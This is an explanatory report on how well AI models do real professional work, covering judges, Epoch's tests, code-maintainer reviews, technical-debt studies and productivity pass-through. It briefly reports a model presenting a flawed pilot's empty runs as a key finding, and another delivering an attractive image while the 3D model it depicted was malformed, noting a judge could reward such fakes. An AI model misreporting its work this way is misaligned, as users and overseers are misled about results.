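In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Catching this required opening the 3D file, which an AI judge may not do reliably. Training on such a judge's scores would reward fake pictures. However, the judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking progress.

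But poor judgement is only one possible reason for failing these projects. Many of them require operating graphical software, which the Center for AI Safety counts among agents' weakest skills. This skill is improving, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Project length doesn't seem to be the problem, because success rates were no lower on projects that took humans longer.

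Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work involve less graphical work and more judgement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had about the same context as a new employee and one attempt per task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but that every piece of work would have needed revision if a person had submitted it.

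In one example of what they mean by poor judgement, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code had run correctly, but a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, as Wei's rule implies.

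In November, Hong (2026) tested the new leaders and four other models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise of "professional outputs that match industry standards" on its launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Epoch's verdict is more independent, but it comes from one small organisation. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the first round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and removing tasks that models can do makes it more likely that they will fail all the rest.

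A strict pass mark produces low scores too. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and a model meets each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. It then meets all 20 only

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of the time. A model could improve steadily on every requirement for years while hardly any of its projects were acceptable, and then pass many of them quite suddenly. So some of the gap between checkable benchmarks and professional work may come from the length of the list, with no special weakness in judgement.

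Other tests show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks, even when the professions overlap. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best models score about 75% on multi-hour tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports on a UC Berkeley test in which agents completed about one task in four. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) give a top score of 12% across eleven specialist fields, including law and finance. They chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, and in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) they and a colleague criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy.

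An example from tax work shows the difference between checkable skill and judgement more clearly than any of these totals. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client called Anna, who had moved out of her flat in August 2024, asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A program can easily check the answer to Anna's question, but a good adviser would also have warned her about the deadline.

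### How the fields compare

The table puts the main results together, starting with the tasks that are easiest to check.

| Task | Check on success | AI results in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Fast and cheap once the proof is formal, almost certain | Settled famous open problems | Choose problems, explain and credit results |
| Win the video game Slay the Spire at its hardest setting | Fast, cheap and exact | Won 20% of runs | The best players win an estimated 85% |
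| Diagnose a written case | Fast and cheap because the answer is on record | 80–83% right, against 36–47% for physicians | Examine and treat patients |
| Forecast public events | Exact but slow, except for past questions | Statistical tie with a professional team | Choose questions and act on the answers |
| Design a protein | Reliable, but needs a laboratory | 35 of 322 attached to their targets | Run experiments and develop drugs |
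| Complete a freelance project | Slow and expensive, needs human evaluators | 15.8% acceptable | Most of the projects |
| Do Epoch's research and design work | Slow, needs staff who know the standard | 65% of criteria met in October, no model up to standard in November | Design experiments, interpret results, revise |
| Write books and courses | Opinions, with sales as a rough guide | More books of lower average quality, accurate but dull first drafts of a course | Notice what is wrong and ask for better |

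The top and bottom of the table mostly fit Wei's rule, as does the split between defined and open-ended work in Epoch's tests. That split is better evidence because the same models did both kinds of work for the same graders. Comparisons between fields are much weaker evidence, since a famous theorem and an animated advertisement differ in almost every way.

Slay the Spire is an exception. A computer can replay the game as often as a trainer likes and immediately detect a win, yet at the hardest setting the best model is far behind the best people. The exception may not last. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic setting. The delay suggests that a perfect check does little to improve models until somebody trains on it or their general skill catches up. This may also explain differences between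 mathematics and programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematics while trailing Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Both fields have good checks, so the difference must come from something else, such as what each developer chose to train for.

Translation is an exception in the other direction. Yang points out that checking a translation properly requires translating the text yourself, yet language models translate well, presumably because they have so many human translations to learn from. Farboodi and colleagues' emphasis on data explains this better than Wei's rule. It also fits forecasting and diagnosis, where models can learn from a long record of questions with known answers.

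## Whether code that passes its tests costs more to maintain

In software, researchers can test more directly than in most fields for quality problems that appear later, because open-source projects keep a public record of every change. They can find out whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's work, and can follow the code for months afterwards.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

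Open-source maintainers have to look after the code they accept, so they judge a change partly by how much work they expect it to create later. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares this kind of review with test results on 18 real tasks from two large projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

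Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task. Much of what needed fixing was unfinished work rather than bad design, and an agent can often write missing documentation when asked.

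METR (2026) later had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass these tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusts each model's result:

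$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of patches accepted}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

The comparison still isn't quite fair to the models, because the human patches had been reviewed before they were merged, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR says that better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems and does not treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

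Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were poorly written. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Across all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This difference could be due to chance, and it shrinks to 4.1 points if one counts only models that led the field at release. If it is real, it suggests that the judgement gap is widening.

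Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail them. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When the maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

Newer models do better on FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed around this problem. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and listed what a patch would need before they would merge it. Some requirements are "blockers", and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the 100-task set in version 1.1, according to LLM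 Reference, although the change of version may explain part of the rise.

One task illustrates a problem that a maintainer can notice but tests can't detect. It asks for a single function that prints every warning to the program's error output. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a tidier version later, so a score of zero partly reflects one person's standards.

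### The same task on two versions of the code

A maintainer who rejects a patch is predicting trouble, and the prediction may be wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured the trouble itself. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each sequence runs as follows:

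1. An agent makes the first change to the project's original code.
2. It attempts the second change twice, once on code that contains the developers' version of the first change and once on code that contains its own.
3. It attempts the third change in the same two ways, so one copy of the code now contains two of its own earlier changes.
4. Hidden tests check every result.

Each pair has the same task, agent and tests, so any difference in success comes from the starting code or from chance. Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which produced 1,996 pairs.

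Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own earlier work (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. On the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gap.

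The gap widens to 14.0 points on a stricter measure, which counts an attempt as successful only if it also passes the tests for all earlier changes. Agents met this standard 33.6% of the time on the developers' code and 19.6% of the time on their own code.

Agent-written code could cause this by being badly organised and therefore hard to change, or by already being wrong. To separate these possibilities, Pan and colleagues split the pairs by whether the agent's code passed all the earlier tests before the new task began. The table gives the agents' success rate on their own code minus their success rate on the developers' code, in percentage points.

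| Agent-written starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |

Pairs that began with failing tests contribute

$$\frac{1349}{1996} \times 7.6 \approx 5.1$$

of the 5.6 points on the simpler measure. The remaining half a point could easily be chance. On the stricter measure, they account for the whole gap. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave to later agents consists mainly of unrepaired failures rather than code that is hard to work with.

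One of their examples shows how a failure spreads. Claude Code had to add a function that reads a list of file changes from text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text too. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it found and copied its earlier method and failed for the same reason.

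The 14-point figure is hard to apply to an ordinary project because the agents never saw the tests they were failing. Such a project usually keeps its tests with the code, and a failure would block the change. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, which any team would notice. In another 26%, the tests failed over things like missing names, and some of those tests may have required the particular names the developers chose. But in 38%, the code ran and did the wrong thing. After failures of this kind, the agents' success rate on new tasks was still 4.4 points lower, so unnoticed wrong code does seem to make later work harder.

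If so, a cheap partial remedy is to keep the tests from every earlier change and run them after each new one, as Pan and colleagues recommend, though this protects only behaviour that somebody thought to test.

SWE-Maintain's evidence that agents' code is no harder to build on is limited. When agents succeeded on both versions, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code. But the typical project had only 1,744 lines of code, and the typical change altered 17 lines in one file. Poor structure probably matters less in a program that small. SWE-Maintain also stops after three changes, while the clinic would take years of changes to discover that it had put its cancellation rule in the wrong module.

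The agent had done well so far in the 647 pairs with no inherited failures, so poor structure could be more common in the other two-thirds, where failing tests would hide its effects. Even among the 647, the confidence interval for solving the new task runs from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better, so a small negative effect remains possible.

Some cases do seem to fit critics' concern that AI-written code causes problems later. In one project, the code had to work with a new version of Python. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the places that the task used. Both versions passed their tests, and both passed again after the next change. Later code then relied on the developer's definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. But of the 647 pairs, 38 succeeded on the strict measure only with the developers' code and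 53 only with the agent's, so these cases don't show an overall disadvantage for the agent's code.

### AI-written changes in public repositories

Real repositories contain far more code than SWE-Maintain, and people maintain much of it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such repositories, covers 302,579 commits, or saved sets of changes, from 6,299 GitHub repositories. Each commit carried an explicit sign that one of five AI assistants had helped to write it. Liu and colleagues used static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it and flag patterns that often cause trouble. They ran the same tools on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether the problems each commit introduced were still in the latest version.

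About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and those commits averaged 17.5 problems each. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to understand or change without necessarily breaking it. A common one was an error handler that catches every kind of error, so that real faults can go unnoticed. Correctness problems made up 6.0% and security problems 4.7%.

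Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still there. The share was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. These figures suggest that teams fix most problems quickly and leave the rest, since steady work through a backlog would probably leave a smaller share of the oldest problems. However, the tools and projects in the sample also changed over time.

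These numbers look less bad when compared with the number of problems the same commits removed. The AI-assisted commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, so by the most common measure they left the code slightly cleaner. But they added more correctness problems than they removed, and about one and a half times as many security problems as they removed. A team could reasonably worry more about those than about untidy code.

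In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied whole projects before and after their first pull request from an agent. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in these projects with the change over the same months in similar projects that had not adopted agents. If warnings rose from 100 to 130 in the projects that adopted agents and from 100 to 110 in the others, the estimated effect would be 20 additional warnings.

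They studied 401 projects with no visible sign of earlier AI tools, matched with 606 others, and 117 projects that had already used AI code editors, matched with 73 others. The table shows the estimated average effects of adopting agents.

| Measure | No earlier AI tool | Earlier AI code editor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% |
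| Code complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Density of duplicated lines | +7.9% | −0.9% |

In the projects without earlier AI tools, all the effects except duplication are statistically significant, but in projects with earlier AI tools, only the rise in complexity is. Those projects apparently got more complex code but no more of it, which would leave them worse off. But their complexity was already significantly raised two months before they adopted agents, so agents can't be the whole explanation. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such early differences are a concern. The duplication figures also give little support to Karpathy's impression that AI-written code is full of copying, at least of whole lines.

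He and colleagues had earlier used much the same method on 807 repositories that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but the code stayed more complex. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the long-term increases as 30% for warnings and 41% for complexity. The agreement between the Cursor study and the one on agents is encouraging, but they share authors and a method, so any bias in that method could affect both.

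Sawada and colleagues measured maintenance directly by following 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the people's files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month on, and over the whole period the agents' files received 1,543 changes and the people's files received 1,695. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of changes to the agents' files and 16.8% of changes to the people's files.

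If agents' code were much harder to keep working, developers would probably repair it more often. But developers may avoid files they don't understand, and some of the agents' files may hardly be used, as Sawada and colleagues point out. Teams may also give agents simpler or less important files to write. Adding features was the most common kind of change to agents' files, perhaps because the first version left out something people needed, or because these files belonged to parts of the product that were still growing.

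People made 83% of the changes to files that agents had created. That figure probably overstates unaided human work, because the researchers identified agents by account name. If a developer had an agent make a change and committed it under their own name, it would count as a human change. People made 93% of the changes to human-written files, so agents did a larger share of the maintenance on agent-created files.

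### Warnings, baselines and old models

A static-analysis warning is only a rough guide to future maintenance costs. An unused variable may waste a few seconds of a reader's time, while a booking rule misplaced in the billing module may cause weeks of extra work, and an ordinary checker cannot detect that the rule is in the wrong module. Liu and colleagues say that their tools do not cover architecture, documentation or the adequacy of tests. They also checked a sample of warnings by hand and found that about 86% of the flagged problems were real.

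Complexity scores may be more informative about structure, but it's unclear how well they predict later trouble for agents. Pan and colleagues measured six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including complexity, extra lines of code and how many other parts of the program they affected. None reliably predicted whether an agent would fail on its own code after succeeding on the developers' code. But the analysis included only 36 such failures, so even a large effect of complexity would have been hard to detect.

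They did find that earlier changes helped when they had already reached the functions that the next task needed. A one-standard-deviation increase in this overlap was associated with 2.2 times the odds that an agent would succeed on its own code where it had failed on the developers' code. An agent may therefore benefit more from earlier work in the right place than from tidy work elsewhere. Nobody can measure this overlap before knowing the next task.

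The evidence linking complexity to cost is somewhat stronger for human developers. According to Sawada and colleagues' summary of the Cursor study, growing technical debt was associated with slower development later. But a project can slow down for many other reasons, such as its developers losing interest, so this finding is far from showing how much each extra unit of complexity costs.

The study also lacks a human baseline. Liu and colleagues reasonably left one out because a commit with no AI label may still contain AI-written code, but without one we can't tell whether 22.7% is a high survival rate. Earlier research that they cite found that code smells in human-written software also often last a long time.

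Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to avoid this by using only human changes from before 2021. Despite its title, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before there are results. The researchers will select issues from a pool of 628,000 in mature projects, restore the code to its state before each was fixed, have agents write their own fixes and compare these with the human ones. They also plan to test whether technical debt builds up faster over successive releases when agents make the changes.

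The plan would supply the missing comparison, but because it uses old issues, the models may have seen the human fixes, or the later code, during training. The results will still rest largely on static analysis. Coppola and colleagues chose GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5 in March 2026, and these are no longer the best open models.

The same is true of most of the evidence above. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the pull requests in METR's first study, dates from early 2025. Sawada and colleagues followed files created by July 2025, and most of the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied adopted agents in the middle of that year. SWE-Maintain used newer models and found no clear disadvantage from agents' code once the earlier tests passed. That could be because models have improved, or equally because the projects were small and agents did the maintenance.

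### Whether better agents will clean up

Even if today's agents do leave a mess, a team might reasonably leave it for next year's agents. Whether this makes sense depends on how quickly the work gets cheaper. Let $c$ be the cost of tidying the code now, $L$ the extra cost that untidy code would add to a later change at today's prices, and $p$ the probability that anyone ever needs that change. If the work will cost a fraction $f$ of today's price by then, waiting is cheaper when

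$$p \times L \times f < c$$

Suppose tidying the clinic's eleven copies would cost $10 today, and leaving them would add $80 to the cost of a change that has a 50% chance of being needed. The expected cost of waiting is $40 at today's prices, so the clinic should tidy now unless prices will fall by more than three-quarters before the change is needed. Cheap agents alone don't justify waiting, because they also make tidying cheaper today. The case for waiting is stronger when a change is far off or unlikely, but it is weak when the surgical department will request the change next month.

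There is some evidence that agents can do this kind of cleaning. The AI-assisted commits in Liu and colleagues' sample removed hundreds of thousands of code smells, and the small difference in tokens in SWE-Maintain suggests that agents don't need many more tokens to work on each other's code. METR thinks it possible but somewhat unlikely that some standards will matter less to agents than to people. Agents type faster and remember more, but METR expects clear and well-tested code to become more useful as a project grows.

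Cleaning up code is harder when it no longer shows what its programmers intended. Suppose that in one of the eleven places where "two hours" appears, it means how long patients must fast before a blood test. An agent that merges all eleven into one cancellation limit would make the program tidier. But once the surgical department gets its 48-hour limit, the program would tell patients to fast for two days. The agent needs to know why each number is there. A stronger model may guess better, but if nobody wrote the reason down, it may have to ask someone who remembers.

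Agents also have to notice that something is wrong. In SWE-Maintain, when the starting code already failed earlier tests, only 1.9% of attempts ended with every test passing. This is weaker evidence against cleaning up the code later than it looks, because nobody asked the agents to repair old faults and they couldn't see the tests. A team that sets an agent to look for faults should do better. But waiting can do harm that later repairs can't undo. If the booking system charges patients the wrong fee for a year, fixing the code won't refund them, and closing a security hole won't recover stolen records.

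A fairer test would give a stronger agent the code a weaker one had left behind, let it clean up first, and then compare how well it completes new tasks in that code and in the developers' code. Pan and colleagues could not test this because they had each system build only on its own work. Their method could do so with small changes, but a company would need results from larger projects with longer histories to decide whether to put off the cleanup.

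## From written code to released software

Messy code may raise a firm's costs later. A more immediate question is how much of the extra code becomes usable software. Pass-through is economists' term for the share of a gain at one stage of production that reaches final output. If agents let a team write 100% more code and the team finishes 30% more features, the pass-through is 30%.

Two large studies from 2026, one among open-source developers and one inside companies, find that output rises by much less than the amount of code written.

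### Open-source developers

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of tools. The oldest is the autocomplete coding assistant, which they studied among people who adopted it in 2022. Interactive agents such as Claude Code edit files and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request. Microsoft supplied usage records for GitHub's own tools, and the researchers identified other users through traces in public code, such as a configuration file that Claude Code reads. Musolff is a paid research consultant for Microsoft, according to the paper's disclosure statement.

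Developers often pick up a new tool just as they start a busy stretch of work, so a before-and-after comparison would count the extra activity as an effect of the tool. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in 2025 is also unreliable, because some apparent non-adopters were probably using AI in private. The researchers instead paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time of year, one year earlier. The estimated effect is the adopter's percentage change minus the paired developer's, as in the difference-in-differences studies of code quality.

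The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum of the three | Docker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines changed | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% | +1,627.8% | +182.6% |
| Files changed | +50.8% | +187.0% | +52.4% | +290.2% | +67.8% |
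| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% | +178.6% | +23.3% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% | +148.3% | +22.1% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% | +52.9% | +3.9% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | no estimate | +30.5% | +12.4% |

The paper's headline figures, rounded to 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases, add up effects from different groups of people. Nobody in the study went from using no AI to using all three tools. The sum for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, because they can't publish releases. A fairer comparison would leave them out of the commits too, and the difference would still be large, with 145% more commits and 30% more releases.

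These figures average each developer's percentage change, so they are a weaker guide to total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. The difference matters here because interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

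Docker is in the table as a check on the method. The researchers identified its users the same way they identified Claude Code's, by a file in their public code. If all of Docker's 23% effect on commits came from people adopting it at busy times, subtracting the same bias from the 109-point effect of interactive agents would still leave about 86 points. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, had no clear lasting effect. So agents very likely increased the amount of code people wrote.

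The evidence on releases is weaker. The gap between interactive agents and Docker is only 8 points, small enough to be due to chance. The estimates were 29% for Claude Code, about 1% for GitHub's interactive agent and about 0% for OpenAI's Codex. Only about 12% of the agent adoptions in the sample count towards the result, because the other developers' projects had no releases in the weeks before adoption.

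For each week, Demirer and colleagues count how many of the projects a developer has worked on in the past twelve weeks published at least one release. A project that already publishes every week could put twice as many features into each release without changing this count. The pass-through of useful features may therefore be higher than the table suggests, but it could also be lower if people publish more small projects that nobody needs.

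### More apps, but no more use

Releases on GitHub may never reach the public, so the same researchers looked at app stores. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, new apps declined for a long time, reaching about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to around 60,000 by mid-2026. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

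Total use of the new apps did not rise in any store with usage data. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat on Apple's and Google's stores and fell on Chrome's, where they had already been falling. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

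From this they conclude that the extra apps brought consumers neither a popular new product nor a better choice of niche ones. The first half of this conclusion seems right. The second is less certain because, as with books, the number of successes can grow even when a larger share of releases fail. If the share of new apps with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps still grows as long as the number of new apps rises by more than half, and on Apple's store it had at least doubled by April 2026. A rating count is also a poor measure of how much an app is worth to the few people who use it. Still, the flat totals are good evidence that a large increase in supply did not bring a comparable increase in use, at least within three months.

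### Inside companies

Public GitHub projects and app stores leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves and for business customers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 companies that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version draws on about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a system for assigning and tracking tasks.

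The analysis compares companies that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later. Before buying such a tool, a company usually has to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a trial. The comparison is fair if the length of this process is unrelated to how fast the company's output would have grown anyway. That assumption is plausible but hard to prove. A company about to build a major product might hurry the approval, and its output would then have risen even without AI.

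Coding assistants had small effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These figures are much lower than those for open-source developers, partly because they average over everyone in a company, including engineers who never used the agents.

Chen and Stratton measured output by counting resolved Jira issues. Teams mark an issue as resolved once the work is in the live product, so resolved issues are a closer measure of finished software than commits are. The number of resolved issues rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12%. The results were similar for "epics", which are whole features or projects.

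Teams might have completed the same number of issues but larger ones, and the count would miss that extra output. To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change, so the issues had probably not become much larger.

A November revision changes the main result. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises it:

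| | August version | November version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code, after adopting agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's upper limit, so "at most 12%" no longer describes the evidence. The extra five months include newer agents, and companies had more time to learn to use them, but the set of companies also changed.

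But the pass-through is still low. The November figures imply that about 38% of the gain in pull requests reached resolved issues. For interactive agents in the open-source study, about 31% of the gain in pull requests reached releases. The two estimates are reassuringly similar given how different the data are, but the uncertainty about issues and releases is large enough that the true shares could be quite different.

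Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment either. They measured employment by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment after agents arrived, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A loss of 27 engineers at a company with 200 would be within that range.

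Job advertisements are less reassuring. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) measured American companies' exposure to AI agents by how closely their share prices moved with the use of agents. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months. Both results could be right, since a company can advertise fewer jobs for some time before its headcount changes much. Companies covered in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) likewise report few layoffs but less hiring. Tsyvinski's measure also depends on what investors expect, while Chen and Stratton observe which companies adopted the tools.

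### The weak-link model

Economists often explain low pass-through with a weak-link model. Making software requires several kinds of work, and a great deal of one kind can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With two inputs, output is then

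$$Y = \left[aX^{-3} + (1-a)H^{-3}\right]^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is AI-assisted work, $H$ is human effort and $a$ is the weight on AI-assisted work. The exponent comes from the elasticity, because (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3.

Suppose the weights are equal, which is a choice made only for illustration, and both inputs start at 1. Output is then also 1. If AI raises $X$ to 2.8, as it did for commits in the summed figures, output becomes

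$$\left[0.5 \times 2.8^{-3} + 0.5\right]^{-1/3} \approx 1.24$$

So a 180% increase in AI-assisted work raises output by about 24%. An unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%, because the first term can't fall below zero. If the elasticity were 1, the same 180% increase would raise output by 67%, and output would have no ceiling.

With $X$ at 2.8, a 10% increase in human effort, $H$, raises the total gain in output from 24% to about 36%. A company that has already bought agents might therefore benefit more from freeing a few hours of its reviewers' time than from buying more agents.

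The paper's own model has six layers: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer combines what arrives from the layer below with further effort, such as checking that several commits work together. If AI multiplies the output of one layer by $G_{s-1}$ and effort at the next layer stays the same, output there is multiplied by

$$G_s = \left[\theta\, G_{s-1}^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

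Here $\theta$ determines how strongly a layer responds to a small increase in the layer below. The researchers chose a $\theta$ of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25 because these values best fit the results for autocomplete, which directly helps only with writing lines. With 3.28 times as many lines, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, then 1.30, 1.19 and 1.13 times as much output at the next three layers, and 1.09 times as many releases. The measured rise in releases was 10.2%, close to the formula's 9%.

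With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only about 9.5%, but interactive agents were associated with a 20.3% rise. The increases in files, commits and pull requests were also much larger than the formula predicts. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help directly with the later layers, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. If so, pass-through should rise as agents take over more of the process, and the 26% ceiling in the two-input example would not be permanent.

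The researchers call the model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive. The model assumes the same two values at every layer and holds human effort fixed, although people could write less code and review more. The Docker results raise a further doubt, because Docker contains no AI but shows much the same decline from lines to releases. From Docker's 183% rise in lines, the same formula predicts 19% more pull requests and 9% more releases, close to the measured 22.1% and 12.4%, though it doesn't fit every layer as well.

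An elasticity of 0.25 is not good evidence of a specific weakness in AI, because it could have other causes. Software production may absorb most of any increase in code, whether people or AI write it, or release counts may respond less than line counts to any change in how people work.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Some conflicting evidence comes from a single company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

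Not all of this came from AI. The researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same months and put the gain from AI at about 46%. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. However, these methods may count some of AI's effect as a general trend. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and possibly zero, in older ones.

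The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features rose faster than the total, so engineers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that were eventually merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the rate at which engineers later reversed changes stayed flat.

So low pass-through from writing code to merging it isn't inevitable. But He and colleagues had no data from an issue tracker, and they say their checks do not show the value of the added code. The company could have doubled its pull requests while its customers noticed little difference. It also gave engineers coding tools with no spending limit, which made it an unusually favourable place for AI.

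### Five explanations for low pass-through

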